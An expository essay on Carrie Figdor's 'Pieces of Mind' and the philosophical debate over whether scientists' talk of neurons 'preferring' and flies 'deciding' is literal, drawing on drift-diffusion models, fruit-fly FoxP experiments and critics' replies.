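# Carrie Figdor's "Pieces of Mind" and the literal reading of psychological words in science

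## The question and four possible answers

Biologists often use psychological words for living things that most people would not credit with a mind. They write that plants and fruit flies decide, neurons prefer some signals to others, and bacteria communicate. Carrie Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that readers should take these words literally, and that the words refer to the same capacities in a fly or a neuron as in a person. Her critics agree that scientists write this way but dispute what the words mean in these uses.

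The book shares its subtitle with an earlier article, *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, which the journal *Synthese* accepted in November 2014. A psychological predicate is a word or phrase that ascribes a mental capacity, state or activity, such as "decides" or "expects". Oxford University Press published the book in 2018. It won an honourable mention for the American Philosophical Association's 2019 Sanders Book Prize, according to the KLI, an Austrian research institute that lists Figdor among its fellows. In 2020 the journal *Mind & Language* published a symposium on the book, with commentaries by Zoe Drayson, Edouard Machery and Eric Schwitzgebel and a reply by Figdor, *Why literalism is still the best game in town*.

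### What the scientists write

Figdor's article collects sentences from several decades of neuroscience. In 2007 Eugene Izhikevich wrote about resonator neurons, cells whose voltage oscillates even when they are not firing. He wrote that such a cell "prefers inputs having frequencies that resonate with the frequency of its subthreshold oscillations", meaning that it responds best to signals that arrive in time with its own rhythm. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who later won a Nobel Prize for their work on vision, had already described a cell in 1962 as "preferring a slit specific in width and orientation". In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported eight units in the rat's hippocampus with "preferred spatial orientations", part of the evidence that led them to propose that the hippocampus works as a map.

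She sets some of these sentences beside others about babies. Four-month-olds prefer looking at moving displays that resemble a person walking to looking at random motion. Infants who have habituated to a puppet jumping twice, so that they look at it less, take an interest again when it jumps three times. Certain neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also habituate, though more slowly than neurons in the amygdala that respond to new sights. Both sets of sentences use the same verbs in the same matter-of-fact tone. That doesn't by itself show that the verbs mean the same thing in both, since one verb can have two meanings, but a reader who takes the baby sentences literally has some reason to explain why the neuron sentences are different.

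Outside neuroscience, Figdor cites papers on deciding in plants and in fruit flies, and one by Eshel Ben-Jacob and colleagues on bacteria that communicate linguistically. In a review of *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova adds a bolder example from the plant biologist Anthony Trewavas, who in 2016 presented the root cap as a case of "plant consciousness or awareness".

All of these come from the peer-reviewed literature, the only source Figdor counts. When a reader of *1. The Problem*, her first post about the book on the Brains blog, brought up Richard Dawkins's "selfish" genes, she replied that popular science was not her concern. Writers addressing the public have good reason to use vivid figures of speech, but research reports are written for colleagues, and the ones she collects otherwise read like ordinary accounts of discoveries. She accepts that scientists use metaphors too, so peer review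 cannot prove that a given verb is literal. But she takes it as grounds for starting from the literal reading and giving it up only for a reason.

Figdor's opponents usually think they have a reason to reject the literal reading. As she describes it, their first reaction to "neurons prefer" is "They don't mean it literally", not that the neuroscientists have too little data. This makes the debate different from the familiar one about animal minds, where philosophers generally start from a theory of belief modelled on people and then ask whether dogs, for example, meet it. Figdor asks when a sentence that ascribes a belief is literal in the first place. If such sentences are literal, we can learn something about what deciding is from findings about flies. Otherwise, the human case remains our only source of information about deciding.

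### Three questions, four views

The dispute is about reference, the thing, property or activity in the world that a word picks out. This differs from what people associate with the word. For most of history people recognised gold by its colour and weight and knew nothing about atomic numbers, yet "gold" referred to the same metal then as now. Chemists changed what people believed about gold and made the word's boundaries more exact. Figdor thinks something similar can happen to "decide" and "prefer".

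García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, arranges the possible readings of the scientists' sentences as a tree of three questions.

| Question about "neurons prefer", "plants decide" and the like | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do the words mean anything here? | Nonsense view | Ask the next question |
| Do the scientists use them literally? | Metaphor view | Ask the next question |
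| Do they refer to the same thing as in the human case? | Technical view | Literalism |

The best-known defenders of the Nonsense view are the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who hold that saying neurons "prefer" something breaks the rules that give the word its meaning. On the Metaphor view, such talk is meaningful but figurative, like "she grasped the idea". Figdor and her reviewers link this view with the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and John Searle.

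Defenders of the Technical view agree with Figdor that the usage is literal, but they think the words have acquired new references. A computer literally stores cookies, for example, but "cookie" in that context doesn't refer to a biscuit. On this view, "prefer" has also acquired a new reference in neuroscience. Figdor discusses two versions. In one, the word refers to a mere pattern of behaviour when scientists use it of a neuron, and to a real mental state when they use it of a person. In the other, it refers to a reduced form of the human capacity, which she calls an "exsanguinated" (bloodless) property. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, the last of her blog posts, she calls the Technical view the strongest competitor to her own. Machery's contribution to the symposium, *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020), is close to the behavioural version. Machery argues that most of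 the new uses merely extend senses that the words already had, possibly behaviourist ones.

The three questions cover every possibility, but Figdor's two versions of the Technical view may not cover every way of answering "no" to the last one. The review of *Pieces of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that a word could refer, in another species, to a fully cognitive capacity that is related to the human one but different from it, not a weaker copy. This matters because much of the book argues for Literalism by eliminating its rivals, and leaving out a rival weakens that argument.

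### What Literalism is, and what it leaves open

Figdor defines Literalism on page 5. It applies to contexts "standardly interpreted as fact-stating", which include research reports but not jokes, fables or bestsellers. She holds that when scientists in those contexts ascribe psychological capacities to the wider range of entities, their words "are best interpreted as literal with sameness of reference". The definition needs both "literal" and "sameness of reference" because defenders of the Technical view accept the first and reject the second. Figdor therefore sometimes calls their reading literal but not Literal, keeping the capital letter for her own position.

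She pairs this with a claim she calls Anti-Exceptionalism, that psychological capacities belong to a far wider range of things than people often assume. Literalism is about what sentences mean, while Anti-Exceptionalism is about what flies, plants and neurons can do, so someone could hold either one alone. They could agree that neuroscientists literally mean that neurons prefer, but think the neuroscientists are wrong, or they could believe that flies really decide, but suspect that the biologists who write this are speaking loosely. Figdor holds both claims. The labels have shifted somewhat, since her 2014 article calls the whole position "Anti-Exceptionalism", while García Rodríguez calls the whole position of the book "Literalism". The two claims are also connected in her reasoning. On Drayson's (2020) reading in *Why I am not a Literalist*, the book's main argument for the claim about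 meaning is that scientists have discovered these capacities in nonhumans.

Much of the resistance to Literalism is directed at claims Figdor doesn't make. She doesn't claim that the scientists' sentences are true. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, another of the blog posts, she allows that the new work might all be bad science and that only humans might turn out to have psychological properties. In that case "neurons prefer" would be false in the same way as a mistaken report about a rock, but Literalism requires only that the sentence can be true or false. She also doesn't say what "prefer" or "predict" refers to. She says only that each word refers to the same thing across the cases, and she leaves it to science to find out what that thing is.

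She is not a panpsychist either, if that means someone who finds mind everywhere in nature. A note in the 2014 article rules this out, since reading the words literally where biologists have applied them does not mean applying them to everything. Schwitzgebel, in *Against the mind package view of minds* (2020), plausibly explains why people hear the larger claim anyway. Many of us tacitly assume that psychological properties come as a package, so that a thing has all of them or none. Anyone who assumes that will hear "this neuron has preferences" as "this neuron has feelings" and find it absurd. Without that assumption, we can accept that something might have preferences but no feelings.

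For the same reason, a Literalist can deny that other organisms have every capacity humans have, and can agree that human capacities are special. Figdor compares them to eyesight. Human vision is exclusively human in the way a human hand is, and a mantis shrimp's vision is exclusive to mantis shrimp in the same way, but nobody concludes that the shrimp doesn't really see. She thinks scientists are coming to treat deciding and preferring the way everyone already treats seeing.

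Some psychological words may not survive the process, just as chemists left orichalcum, a metal mentioned by ancient writers, out of the periodic table. Figdor expects a mature science of the mind to keep some everyday psychological concepts and not others, so she is not vindicating all of common sense about the mind. She also takes no side on whether mental states are anything more than patterns of behaviour, so a behaviourist can be a Literalist, provided they apply their behaviourism to people as well as flies.

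Figdor rejects the idea that we already know what psychological capacities are simply from having them. She accepts that we can learn about minds from our own case, but she objects to using the human form of a capacity as the standard for what counts as a real instance of it. She calls this anthropocentrism, though "the human standard" is a handier name.

### Plants and bacteria

The book's second chapter covers plants and bacteria, whose behaviour has turned out to be more flexible than biologists once supposed. Researchers have credited plants with learning, individuality and making choices. *Mimosa pudica*, for example, folds its leaves when something jolts it. After a long run of harmless drops it stops folding them, but it still folds them in response to a different disturbance, which suggests that it is not simply exhausted. Biologists would readily call this habituation in an animal.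 Dodder, a parasitic vine that must find a host soon after it sprouts, provides an example of what researchers call choice. Seedlings placed between a tomato plant and wheat, which is a poor host, tend to grow towards the tomato, guided by the chemicals it gives off.

Microbiologists describe the signalling systems of bacterial colonies as communication and group decision-making. The best understood is quorum sensing. Each cell releases a signalling molecule, whose concentration rises with the number of cells nearby. Above a threshold, the cells all switch on the same genes, such as genes for giving off light, which would achieve little if one cell did it alone. Single bacteria, which biologists used to regard as bags of chemicals, also have internal machinery for detecting and processing signals. A swimming *E. coli* in effect compares the concentration of food around it now with that of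 a few seconds ago, and changes direction more often when the food is thinning out. Ben-Jacob and colleagues have extended the vocabulary of cooperation to communication among cancer cells.

Figdor calls the reasoning in these cases qualitative analogy. Researchers observe that a plant or a bacterium resembles, in its behaviour or structure, something that already has the capacity, so they extend the word to it. In *2. The Evidence*, also on the Brains blog, she writes that much of the evidence for the new uses is so far of this kind.

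Such comparisons are real evidence, and in Figdor's view their growing number puts the burden of proof on those who would reject the literal reading. But they start from humans, or from animals quite like them, so a plant's choosing counts as choosing only to the extent that it looks like ours. A sceptic can always reply that plants have no brain and don't deliberate or weigh reasons. Further experiments may shorten this list of differences, but they can't remove the underlying weakness, which is that humans remain the standard. The field's vocabulary reflects the same standard. Lee, in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, notes that plants, bacteria and slime moulds lack the full suite of capacities found in humans and other animals, and that some researchers therefore speak of "minimal cognition", a term that defines their cognition by comparison with the fuller kind.

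The biologists do not always insist on being taken literally, either. In 2007 a group of plant scientists attacked the term "plant neurobiology", and Trewavas, one of the most committed champions of plant intelligence, agreed that it was a metaphor, since plants have no neurons. He defended it as a useful one because some plant structures carry information much as neurons do. Figdor can accept this, because her claim is about verbs such as "decide" and the metaphor here is a noun. But the example shows how easily an argument from resemblance can end up supporting only a metaphor. To displace the human standard, she needs a likeness that is "independent of qualitative similarity to the human case", as she puts it in a passage Drayson quotes. She looks for it in mathematical models that scientists have fitted to people, flies and neurons alike.

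## The argument from shared mathematical models

An equation written for one subject sometimes turns out to fit another. A well-known case in biology is the Lotka-Volterra model, which the mathematician Vito Volterra used in the 1920s to explain changes in the fish populations of the Adriatic. It has one equation for the number of prey, N, and one for the number of predators, P:

dN/dt = aN − bNP

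dP/dt = cNP − mP

Prey multiply at the rate a, and predators eat them at a rate that depends on how often the two meet, which in turn depends on the number of prey, N, times the number of predators, P. Predators multiply by eating prey and die at the rate m. The populations cycle as prey become plentiful, predators increase, prey collapse, and predators starve.

In *The Evidence*, Figdor borrows an account of models from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. A model consists of a structure, here the two equations, and a construal, the modeller's statement of what the symbols stand for. For the Adriatic, N might stand for cod and P for sharks. Other scientists have since applied the equations to rabbits and foxes, to jobs and wages, and to the tips of growing blood vessels and the chemical that attracts them. Figdor regards a good fit as objective evidence because scientists, though they choose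 where to try a model, can't choose whether the data will fit, and because the fit doesn't depend on whether the new case strikes anyone as similar to the old one.

The words "predator" and "prey" still apply literally when the equations are used for foxes and rabbits, because foxes eat rabbits. But economists who use the equations for wages and jobs have to give the symbols a new meaning. The fit shows that two systems change in the same pattern, but we need a further reason to apply the same words to both. Figdor's argument depends on the extension of psychological models being more like the first case than the second.

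### A model of deciding

Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff developed to explain how people make quick choices between two options. Suppose someone is watching a cloud of flickering dots and has to press a key to say whether most of them are moving left or right. Each moment of watching provides a little unreliable evidence. The model adds it all up in a single quantity, x, which starts at zero and in each short interval dt changes by

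dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct answer. It is high when the motion is obvious and low when it is hard to see. The term dW is a random nudge, as likely to go one way as the other, and s sets the size of the nudges. The process stops when x reaches either +A, which gives the correct answer, or −A, which gives the wrong one. Two formulas follow:

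accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−2Av/s²))

mean decision time = (A/v) tanh(Av/s²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. With s = 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

| Case | Drift rate v | Threshold A | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Poor evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
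| Poor evidence, more caution | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 3.05 |

Halving the drift rate makes choices slower and less accurate. Doubling the threshold restores the accuracy, but each choice then takes more than three times as long. This is the trade-off between speed and accuracy. To predict a full reaction time, psychologists add a constant for everything that isn't deciding, such as taking in the picture and pressing the key.

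### Flies choosing between smells

*FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila* (DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck, 2014) applied the model to fruit flies after researchers had already fitted it to monkeys and pigeons. The team used electric shocks to train flies to avoid an odour at a particular concentration. Then they put each fly in a narrow chamber with that concentration at one end and a weaker one at the other. The two streams of air met in a zone 7 millimetres wide. Flies slowed down as they entered it, paused near the boundary, and then left in one direction or the other. The team took the time between entry and exit as the reaction time.

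InteractiveFly's *Forkhead box P*, an online digest of research on a fly gene, reports that flies almost always chose correctly when the weaker odour was a tenth or a fifth as strong as the other, but did no better than chance when it was nine-tenths as strong. Cherwell's *Oxford research finds that fruit flies think before acting*, a student newspaper report based on an interview with DasGupta, says that easy choices took about 1.5 seconds and the hardest up to 3. Much of that time was spent walking. *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues, 2018), which used the same task, estimated that about 1.3 seconds of the reaction time had nothing to do with deciding.

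The experimenters ruled out some other explanations. A faint smell didn't explain the flies' slowness, since the hardest trials had the most odour in the chamber overall. The flies also weren't walking more slowly in hard trials, since the time they took to cross other parts of the chamber stayed the same. Harder choices also took longer when the researchers hid the odour in a background of a different one, or mixed the two in varying proportions.

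In a pilot search through 41 mutant strains, the team found that flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene learned as accurately as normal flies but took longer to choose, especially when the concentrations were close. To fit the model to these flies, the team lowered the drift rate by 38% and raised the threshold. In the units of the table above, the lower drift rate would by itself reduce accuracy from 0.88 to 0.78. Raising the threshold from 1 to 1.61 would restore accuracy, but the two changes together would increase mean decision time from 0.76 to 1.98. In the University of Oxford's *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014), DasGupta compares the process to a bucket filling with water to a certain level, and says that in the mutants either the water flows in at a trickle or the bucket leaks.

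Figdor mentions that mutations in human genes related to FoxP cause cognitive deficits. This link is easy to overstate, and Miesenböck warned against calling FoxP a "decision-making gene". *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* (2025) found no effect of FoxP mutations on which actions flies chose during courtship. Another group suggested that the mutants' slowness might be a problem with movement.

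Later work by Groschner and colleagues makes that last suggestion harder to defend. They traced the effect to about 160 cells in the fly's brain. The voltage in each cell climbs in steps as signals arrive, until the cell fires. The mutation gives these cells too many of a certain potassium channel, which damps the climb. When the researchers suppressed the channel in those cells, the mutants chose at normal speed. The time the cells took to fire after a change in odour also predicted how long flies took to decide. So "accumulating evidence" seems to describe something inside the fly as well as a pattern in its behaviour.

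Groschner and colleagues described the mutants as having a lower drift rate and less noise, whereas the earlier paper described a lower drift rate and a higher threshold. These descriptions can be equivalent, because multiplying the drift rate (v), threshold (A) and noise (s) by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. Even for a single species, the behavioural data don't determine what each symbol stands for.

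### Neurons and expected rewards

Figdor's other case is the temporal-difference model, which describes how an animal learns that, for example, a tone means juice is coming. Learning depends on the gap between the reward the animal predicted and the reward it got:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the future reward predicted at this moment, r is the reward that then arrives, and V(next) is the prediction a moment later. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. After each step, the learner shifts V(now) by a fraction of the error.

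In a simple example, the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. Before any learning, every prediction is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the tone brings a prediction of 1. Because nothing predicts the tone, it now produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and other neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. The cells fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, the burst came at the signal instead, and when the juice did not come, firing dipped at the moment it was due. Some cells elsewhere in the brain become more active while an animal waits for a reward, much as one would expect from V.

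Figdor thinks the temporal-difference model's success with neurons justifies a literal reading of words such as "anticipate" and "expect". She answers the objection that the data don't require such words by saying that scientists developed the model "to explain phenomena to which these concepts already applied". But the case for neurons is weaker than the case for flies. The drift-diffusion model fits the choices of a whole fly, just as it fits those of a whole person. A dopamine neuron's firing matches only one quantity in the temporal-difference model, and the monkey, not the neuron, learns to expect juice. Someone could accept the model completely and still say that the neuron signals the monkey's prediction error without expecting anything itself. Whether parts can share the capacities of wholes is a further dispute.

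### The New Argument

Figdor turns such cases into what she calls the New Argument, modelled on a traditional argument for believing that other people have minds.

| Step | Argument for other minds | New Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | My mental states cause my behaviour. | My decision-making processes cause my choosing behaviour. |
| 2 | Other people behave much as I do. | Scientists have a quantitative model of decision-making that covers my choosing and that of others. |
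| 3 | Either mental states cause their behaviour too, or I am unique. | Either the construal is the same for them, or I am unique and it has to change. |
| 4 | The former is the better hypothesis, because it explains both cases. | The former is the better hypothesis, because it explains all the cases. |
| 5 | So other people probably have mental states. | So the others probably have decision-making processes. |

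In the New Argument, the "others" can include flies. Figdor says that anyone who accepts the older argument should accept this one too. She isn't trying to refute people who doubt that there are other minds, and she doesn't mind if someone who finds the older argument weak rejects both.

The comparison is less exact than it looks, because the third step leaves out an option. When the others are all human, I have little reason to treat myself as different from everyone else. When the others are flies, I could use one construal for all people, and for monkeys too, and another for flies, without thinking that I'm unique. Figdor could change the step to be about whether humans are unique, but critics would then point to differences between humans and flies, and she would have to show that these don't matter.

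Tony Wagstaff, a reader of her blog post, proposed one such difference. He said that people can decide to go to the cinema and then not go, whereas a mechanism has no choice but to act as it does. Figdor replied that the model allows for other processes between a decision and an act. She asked where the regress would stop if a real decision required a further decision about whether to act on it. If Wagstaff meant free will, she added, philosophers dispute whether humans have it, so by this standard it would be debatable whether even humans make decisions.

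### From a good fit to a shared capacity

Engineers use the equations of fluid dynamics to predict road traffic, but nobody concludes that traffic is a liquid. The equations work because the rate of flow varies with density in much the same way in traffic as in fluids. Drayson asks why a fly should count as a decision-maker just because the drift-diffusion model fits its behavior. She adds that the model isn't evidence even that humans make decisions, since psychologists assumed this when they built it. So she thinks Figdor needs to explain how it can be evidence that flies do.

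Figdor answers that modellers explicitly intend the same construal across species. That distinguishes the fly study from the traffic models, whose users don't claim to be describing a liquid. Drayson replies that a modeller's intentions aren't enough to establish what we can learn about the world from a model. She is right, and her objection is a serious problem for the claim that flies decide. It is less serious for Literalism, which is a claim about what scientists' words mean, because scientists' intentions are good evidence of what they mean.

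Traffic also shares with water the properties the equations describe, density and rate of flow. So the force of the example depends on whether "decides" is more like "flows" or more like "is a liquid". If deciding is accumulating evidence up to a threshold and settling on an option, flies decide as literally as traffic flows. If it also requires something else, such as considering reasons, the model captures only part of deciding, and a good fit doesn't show whether flies have the rest.

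Figdor herself accepts that the model can fit things that don't make decisions. On page 86 she imagines that it fits an inanimate object, such as a body of water. The fit would be "relevant scientific evidence that the body of water makes decisions", she says, but we would have "legitimate scientific reasons" for denying that it does. The example isn't far-fetched, since the model derives directly from the physics of small particles diffusing in a fluid, according to an article from Goldsmiths, University of London. Drayson responds that if other evidence can outweigh the model's fit to water, it can also outweigh the model's fit to flies.

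The concession also rules out using the models to fix what the words refer to, which Drayson notices Figdor sometimes seems to do. "Decides" would then apply to whatever the drift-diffusion model fits, so the water would be a decision-maker by definition. This would stipulate how to use the word without showing anything new about flies.

Drayson offers other models of human decision-making as evidence against the claim that flies decide. Some describe a person who identifies a goal, retrieves options from long-term memory and picks a rule for comparing them. Others describe activity in the lateral intraparietal cortex, a brain area that flies don't have. She says neither kind of model has worked for flies.

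Her point about brains has not held up well. Groschner and colleagues had linked flies' decisions to particular neurons two years before she wrote, and *Response competition between neurons and antineurons in the mushroom body* (2021) treats accumulation to a threshold as a general principle in monkeys, zebrafish and flies. *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions* (2023) points out, however, that studies of monkeys mostly look for accumulating evidence in how often neurons fire, whereas in flies it appears in voltage changes too small to make a neuron fire.

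The models of reasoning are better evidence for Drayson. Figdor objects that such models take "an ideal hyperrational, baroquely complicated human cognizer" as the standard. People also make simple choices, such as whether to go left or right around an obstacle, and rarely list their options first. Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model started with humans too, so it should be just as suspect. I think a model's origin matters less than what a creature must be able to do to fit it, and a fly can fit this one without language or a cortex. But that supports only a shared capacity for quick, simple choices, and most people associate much more than that with deciding. In her reply to the symposium, Figdor concludes that these criticisms leave Literalism stronger.

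### What the scientists take for granted

García Rodríguez objects instead that the model helps to show which processes flies' decisions involve, but not whether flies make decisions at all. It supports the claim that flies accumulate evidence only if we have already granted that they make decisions. Figdor herself writes that the fly study "did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". Its aim was to see whether the mutation affected how they made them.

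To show why simplicity can't fill the gap, García Rodríguez imagines a world in which all humans but one have died out, leaving automata that look and behave exactly like people. The survivor wrongly concludes that the automata have minds, since that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour. García Rodríguez argues that once someone seriously raises the possibility that flies have no psychological capacities, simplicity alone won't rule it out. He makes the same point about neurons. If psychological concepts "already applied" to them for qualitative reasons, then the argument still relies heavily on the qualitative comparisons that the models were supposed to improve on.

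His standard is demanding, since an inference to the best explanation never excludes every alternative. The fly experiment also tested more than he allows. The flies might have taken equally long over every pair of odours, as we would expect if they were simply reacting, and then the model would have failed. Miesenböck told the University of Oxford that the findings revealed "a surprising mental capacity that has previously been unrecognised". The quotation comes from a press release, which isn't the kind of source Figdor relies on, but it suggests that Miesenböck hadn't taken the capacity for granted.

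*Beyond the human standard in the cognitive domain* (Figdor, 2020) responds to the charge that the argument from analogy is too weak to support Literalism. According to *Reply to Figdor* (García Rodríguez, 2020), Figdor says that this argument plays only a supporting role and that her main argument appeals to scientific practice. On her view, scientists who extend a model to flies assume that the flies are doing something cognitive, and they can't be blamed for not proving this first, because extending a model involves assuming it. García Rodríguez answers that he isn't blaming the scientists, who aren't trying to work out where psychological words properly apply. Figdor is trying to work this out, and he argues that she can't settle the question by pointing out that scientists assume an answer.

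This rejoinder works against the claim that flies really decide, but it is weaker against Literalism, because what scientists assume is evidence of what they mean. A biologist who takes a model of human decisions, keeps its labels and assumes that flies make decisions is probably using "decision" in the same sense for both. García Rodríguez says that this would merely repeat the premise. But a defender of the Technical view could agree that biologists assume flies "decide" and still deny that the word refers to what people do, so the conclusion goes beyond the premise.

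That step leads back to the everyday word only if psychologists were using it in its everyday sense. Smortchkova doubts that they were in her review of *Pieces of Mind*. The models were already highly abstract when psychologists applied them to people. The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a quantity reaching a threshold, which leaves out nearly everything involved in a decision such as whether to change jobs. A defender of common sense could say that psychologists' use of "decide" was never literal, and that biologists have extended that non-literal use. Figdor would then have shown that the word refers to the same thing in a student pressing a key and a fly avoiding a smell, but not that either is deciding in the ordinary sense. She could fairly reply that we ordinarily call the student's choice a decision, even if it is a very simple one.

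Smortchkova also doubts that such models are available, or useful, for every capacity. Scientists still disagree about whether animals have episodic memory, the memory of particular past events, and whether infants who can't yet talk understand other people's minds. She suspects that these disagreements are partly about method and don't just reflect a reluctance to give up the human standard. García Rodríguez notes that Figdor's own book discusses no mathematical models of plants or bacteria, so her case for applying psychological words to them literally still depends on how closely they resemble us.

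## Whether the human case fixes what the words mean

Figdor thinks that having minds doesn't give us the final say on what counts as deciding. Someone could accept that one model fits both people and flies and still insist that deciding is something people do, so flies must be doing something else. Figdor's answer starts from her comparison with gold. Atomic numbers gave chemists a reliable way to tell gold from pyrite, which only looks like it, and jewellers didn't have the final say on what was gold just because they had used the word first.

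In her first blog post, Figdor compares psychology today to chemistry when the periodic table arrived and gave chemists objective criteria for sorting samples into elements. She expects scientists to separate what any creature needs in order to decide from the "bells and whistles" of the human way of doing it. The cases needn't be exactly alike. Figdor points out in her 2014 article that chemists count all isotopes of oxygen as oxygen, even though they differ from one another.

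The comparison shows that psychological words could change in this way, but not that they are changing, and Figdor says an opponent could plausibly deny that they are. Chemists could sort gold from pyrite because they had found the property that makes something gold, and psychologists have found no equivalent property for deciding. Fitting the drift-diffusion model can't be that property, since Figdor accepts that the model might fit a body of water. "Decide" could also turn out to be like "jade". In the nineteenth century, chemists found that "jade" covered two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and people went on calling both jade. If "decide" is like that, psychologists and biologists both use it literally, but they are talking about different things.

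### The case for metaphor

The best argument for the Metaphor view is that, as a referee for Figdor's 2014 article wrote, ascribing a preference to a person has "an extraordinary number of inferential consequences", whereas ascribing one to a neuron merely redescribes its behaviour colourfully. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog post *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* (2015) made a similar point about a dog called Toby, who prefers hamburger but eats his dog food and leaves the meat on the counter because he believes he will get into trouble for taking it. Toby's preference explains what he does only in combination with his other mental states, and it is hard to think of a similar sentence about a neuron.

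Other readers pointed out that scientists often use figures of speech in earnest. Biologists say a creature is "designed" to fly without believing in a designer, and chemists say atoms "prefer" to have eight electrons in their outer shell. So the neuroscientists' matter-of-fact tone isn't a reliable sign that they are speaking literally.

In a response that Schwitzgebel added to the post, Figdor asked who had "naturally" thought that Hubel and Wiesel meant their descriptions of their data metaphorically. She thinks people call these uses metaphorical because they have already ruled out the literal reading, not because they have analysed the language. Her book goes through the usual tests for metaphor, such as whether the literal reading sounds incongruous. According to García Rodríguez, she finds that these tests are either inconclusive about "neurons prefer" or conclusive only if we assume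 that the core meaning of "prefer" is specifically human, which is the assumption she disputes.

That is a fair answer to people who simply assert that the usage is metaphorical, but the argument about inferences doesn't assume that only humans have preferences, since Toby passes. A better reply is that a person's preference supports so many inferences partly because the person also has beliefs, memories and plans. A neuron's preference may support few because the neuron lacks those things, not because it lacks a preference. The atoms are harder for Figdor, because she sets no limits in advance on where psychological words may apply. She would have to say that chemists, unlike neuroscientists, have no evidence that would justify a literal reading.

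### Pirouetting and rotating

Figdor's 2014 article draws on linguistics to test whether being human is part of what psychological verbs mean. "The earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor, because part of the meaning of "pirouette" is that a ballet dancer is doing the turning. "The earth rotates" is literal, and dancers also literally rotate whenever they pirouette. Figdor argues that if psychological verbs applied literally only to humans, they should behave like "pirouette".

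Linguists arrange verbs in hierarchies where each verb names a particular way of doing what the verb above it names. To whisper is to talk in a certain way, and to talk is to communicate in a certain way. In WordNet, a large database of English words, these hierarchies rarely have more than four levels, while those for nouns can have 15 or more. We can learn about psychological verbs from their position in these hierarchies, though not from the shallowness alone. Verbs that specify a lot about who is acting, or on what, tend to be near the bottom, and people use them rarely. We should find "prefer" near the bottom if only humans could do it.

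WordNet lists four senses of "prefer". Two are rare and apply only to human affairs, such as paying one creditor before the others. The two common ones are liking something better and choosing between alternatives. Figdor traced these up through the database to more general verbs, such as "want" and "see", and found routes with no explicit restriction to humans. She found a similar mixture in the linguist Beth Levin's classification of more than 3,000 verbs, which groups them by the sentence patterns they allow. Even the class for psychological states includes verbs that people often apply to nonhumans, such as "startle" and "stimulate".

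Figdor accepts that some psychological verbs may be exclusively human, perhaps "covet" and "idolize", but she doubts that "want" and "like" are. People use general verbs like these more often than specific ones, saying "want" more than "crave" and "turn" more than "twirl". With nouns, the more specific word can be the more common one, as "dog" is more common than "mammal". Figdor concludes that common verbs carry less information than common nouns about the particular things they apply to, so people can apply these verbs to new subjects without changing their reference.

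This is good evidence against the idea that English reserves these verbs for people. It doesn't show that neurons have preferences, and Figdor doesn't claim that it does. She says that the linguistics answers her opponents, while the evidence about neurons comes from neuroscience. The linguistics also doesn't show that every use of an unrestricted verb is literal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett once explained why a lectern stays where it is by ascribing wants to it. On Figdor's account, the verb "want" doesn't exclude lecterns, but few people would take Dennett's explanation literally.

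The same research also includes a finding that helps her opponents. When a verb and a noun don't fit together, people usually adjust the verb. They take "moved" in "The crowd was moved by his face" to mean emotionally moved, not physically moved. In the same way, "prefer" could take on a thinner sense when its subject is a neuron. Figdor observes in a note that a verb can have several senses and still keep the same reference, but this doesn't show that "prefer" has kept its reference here. Schwitzgebel reported that by 2015 she was giving the technical linguistics less weight and concentrating on how words change as people defer to scientists.

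### The search for a dividing line

On the Technical view, the reference of psychological words has changed in these scientific uses, as the reference of "cookie" did when programmers started to use it. Figdor replies that such changes usually leave traces. Writers often put a word in scare quotes when they first give it a new reference, but the scientists she cites generally don't. Combining the old and new uses in one sentence should also sound like a pun, as in "The child and the computer both had a cookie". Figdor thinks her sentences about babies' and neurons' preferences can be combined without sounding like one. But linguists use this test to find sharp boundaries between meanings, so it could miss a smaller shift.

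Figdor's main challenge to defenders of the Technical view is to draw a principled line between the human and nonhuman uses without taking the human standard for granted. Against the behavioural version, she asks what justifies treating deciding as a mental process in people but as mere behaviour in flies when the same model fits both. Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, can't justify the difference, because it doesn't distinguish humans from nonhumans. People often suggest to her that free will separates the two uses, but they would have to show both that preferring requires free will and that only humans have it.

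A reader of *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* offered a more promising argument. A neuron that "prefers" rightward motion is one that responds most strongly when something moves to the right. Neuroscientists also call this tuning, and the reader thought they would happily drop the word "prefer" if it caused confusion and show a graph instead. The reader added that tuning doesn't require the neuron to represent anything, whereas preferring in the psychological sense perhaps does. Representation doesn't separate humans from everything else, since dogs and maybe flies could represent their options. But a graph isn't enough to distinguish neurons from babies, because psychologists measure babies' preferences by how long they look at things, which can also be plotted. Someone would have to show that the babies are representing something and the neurons aren't.

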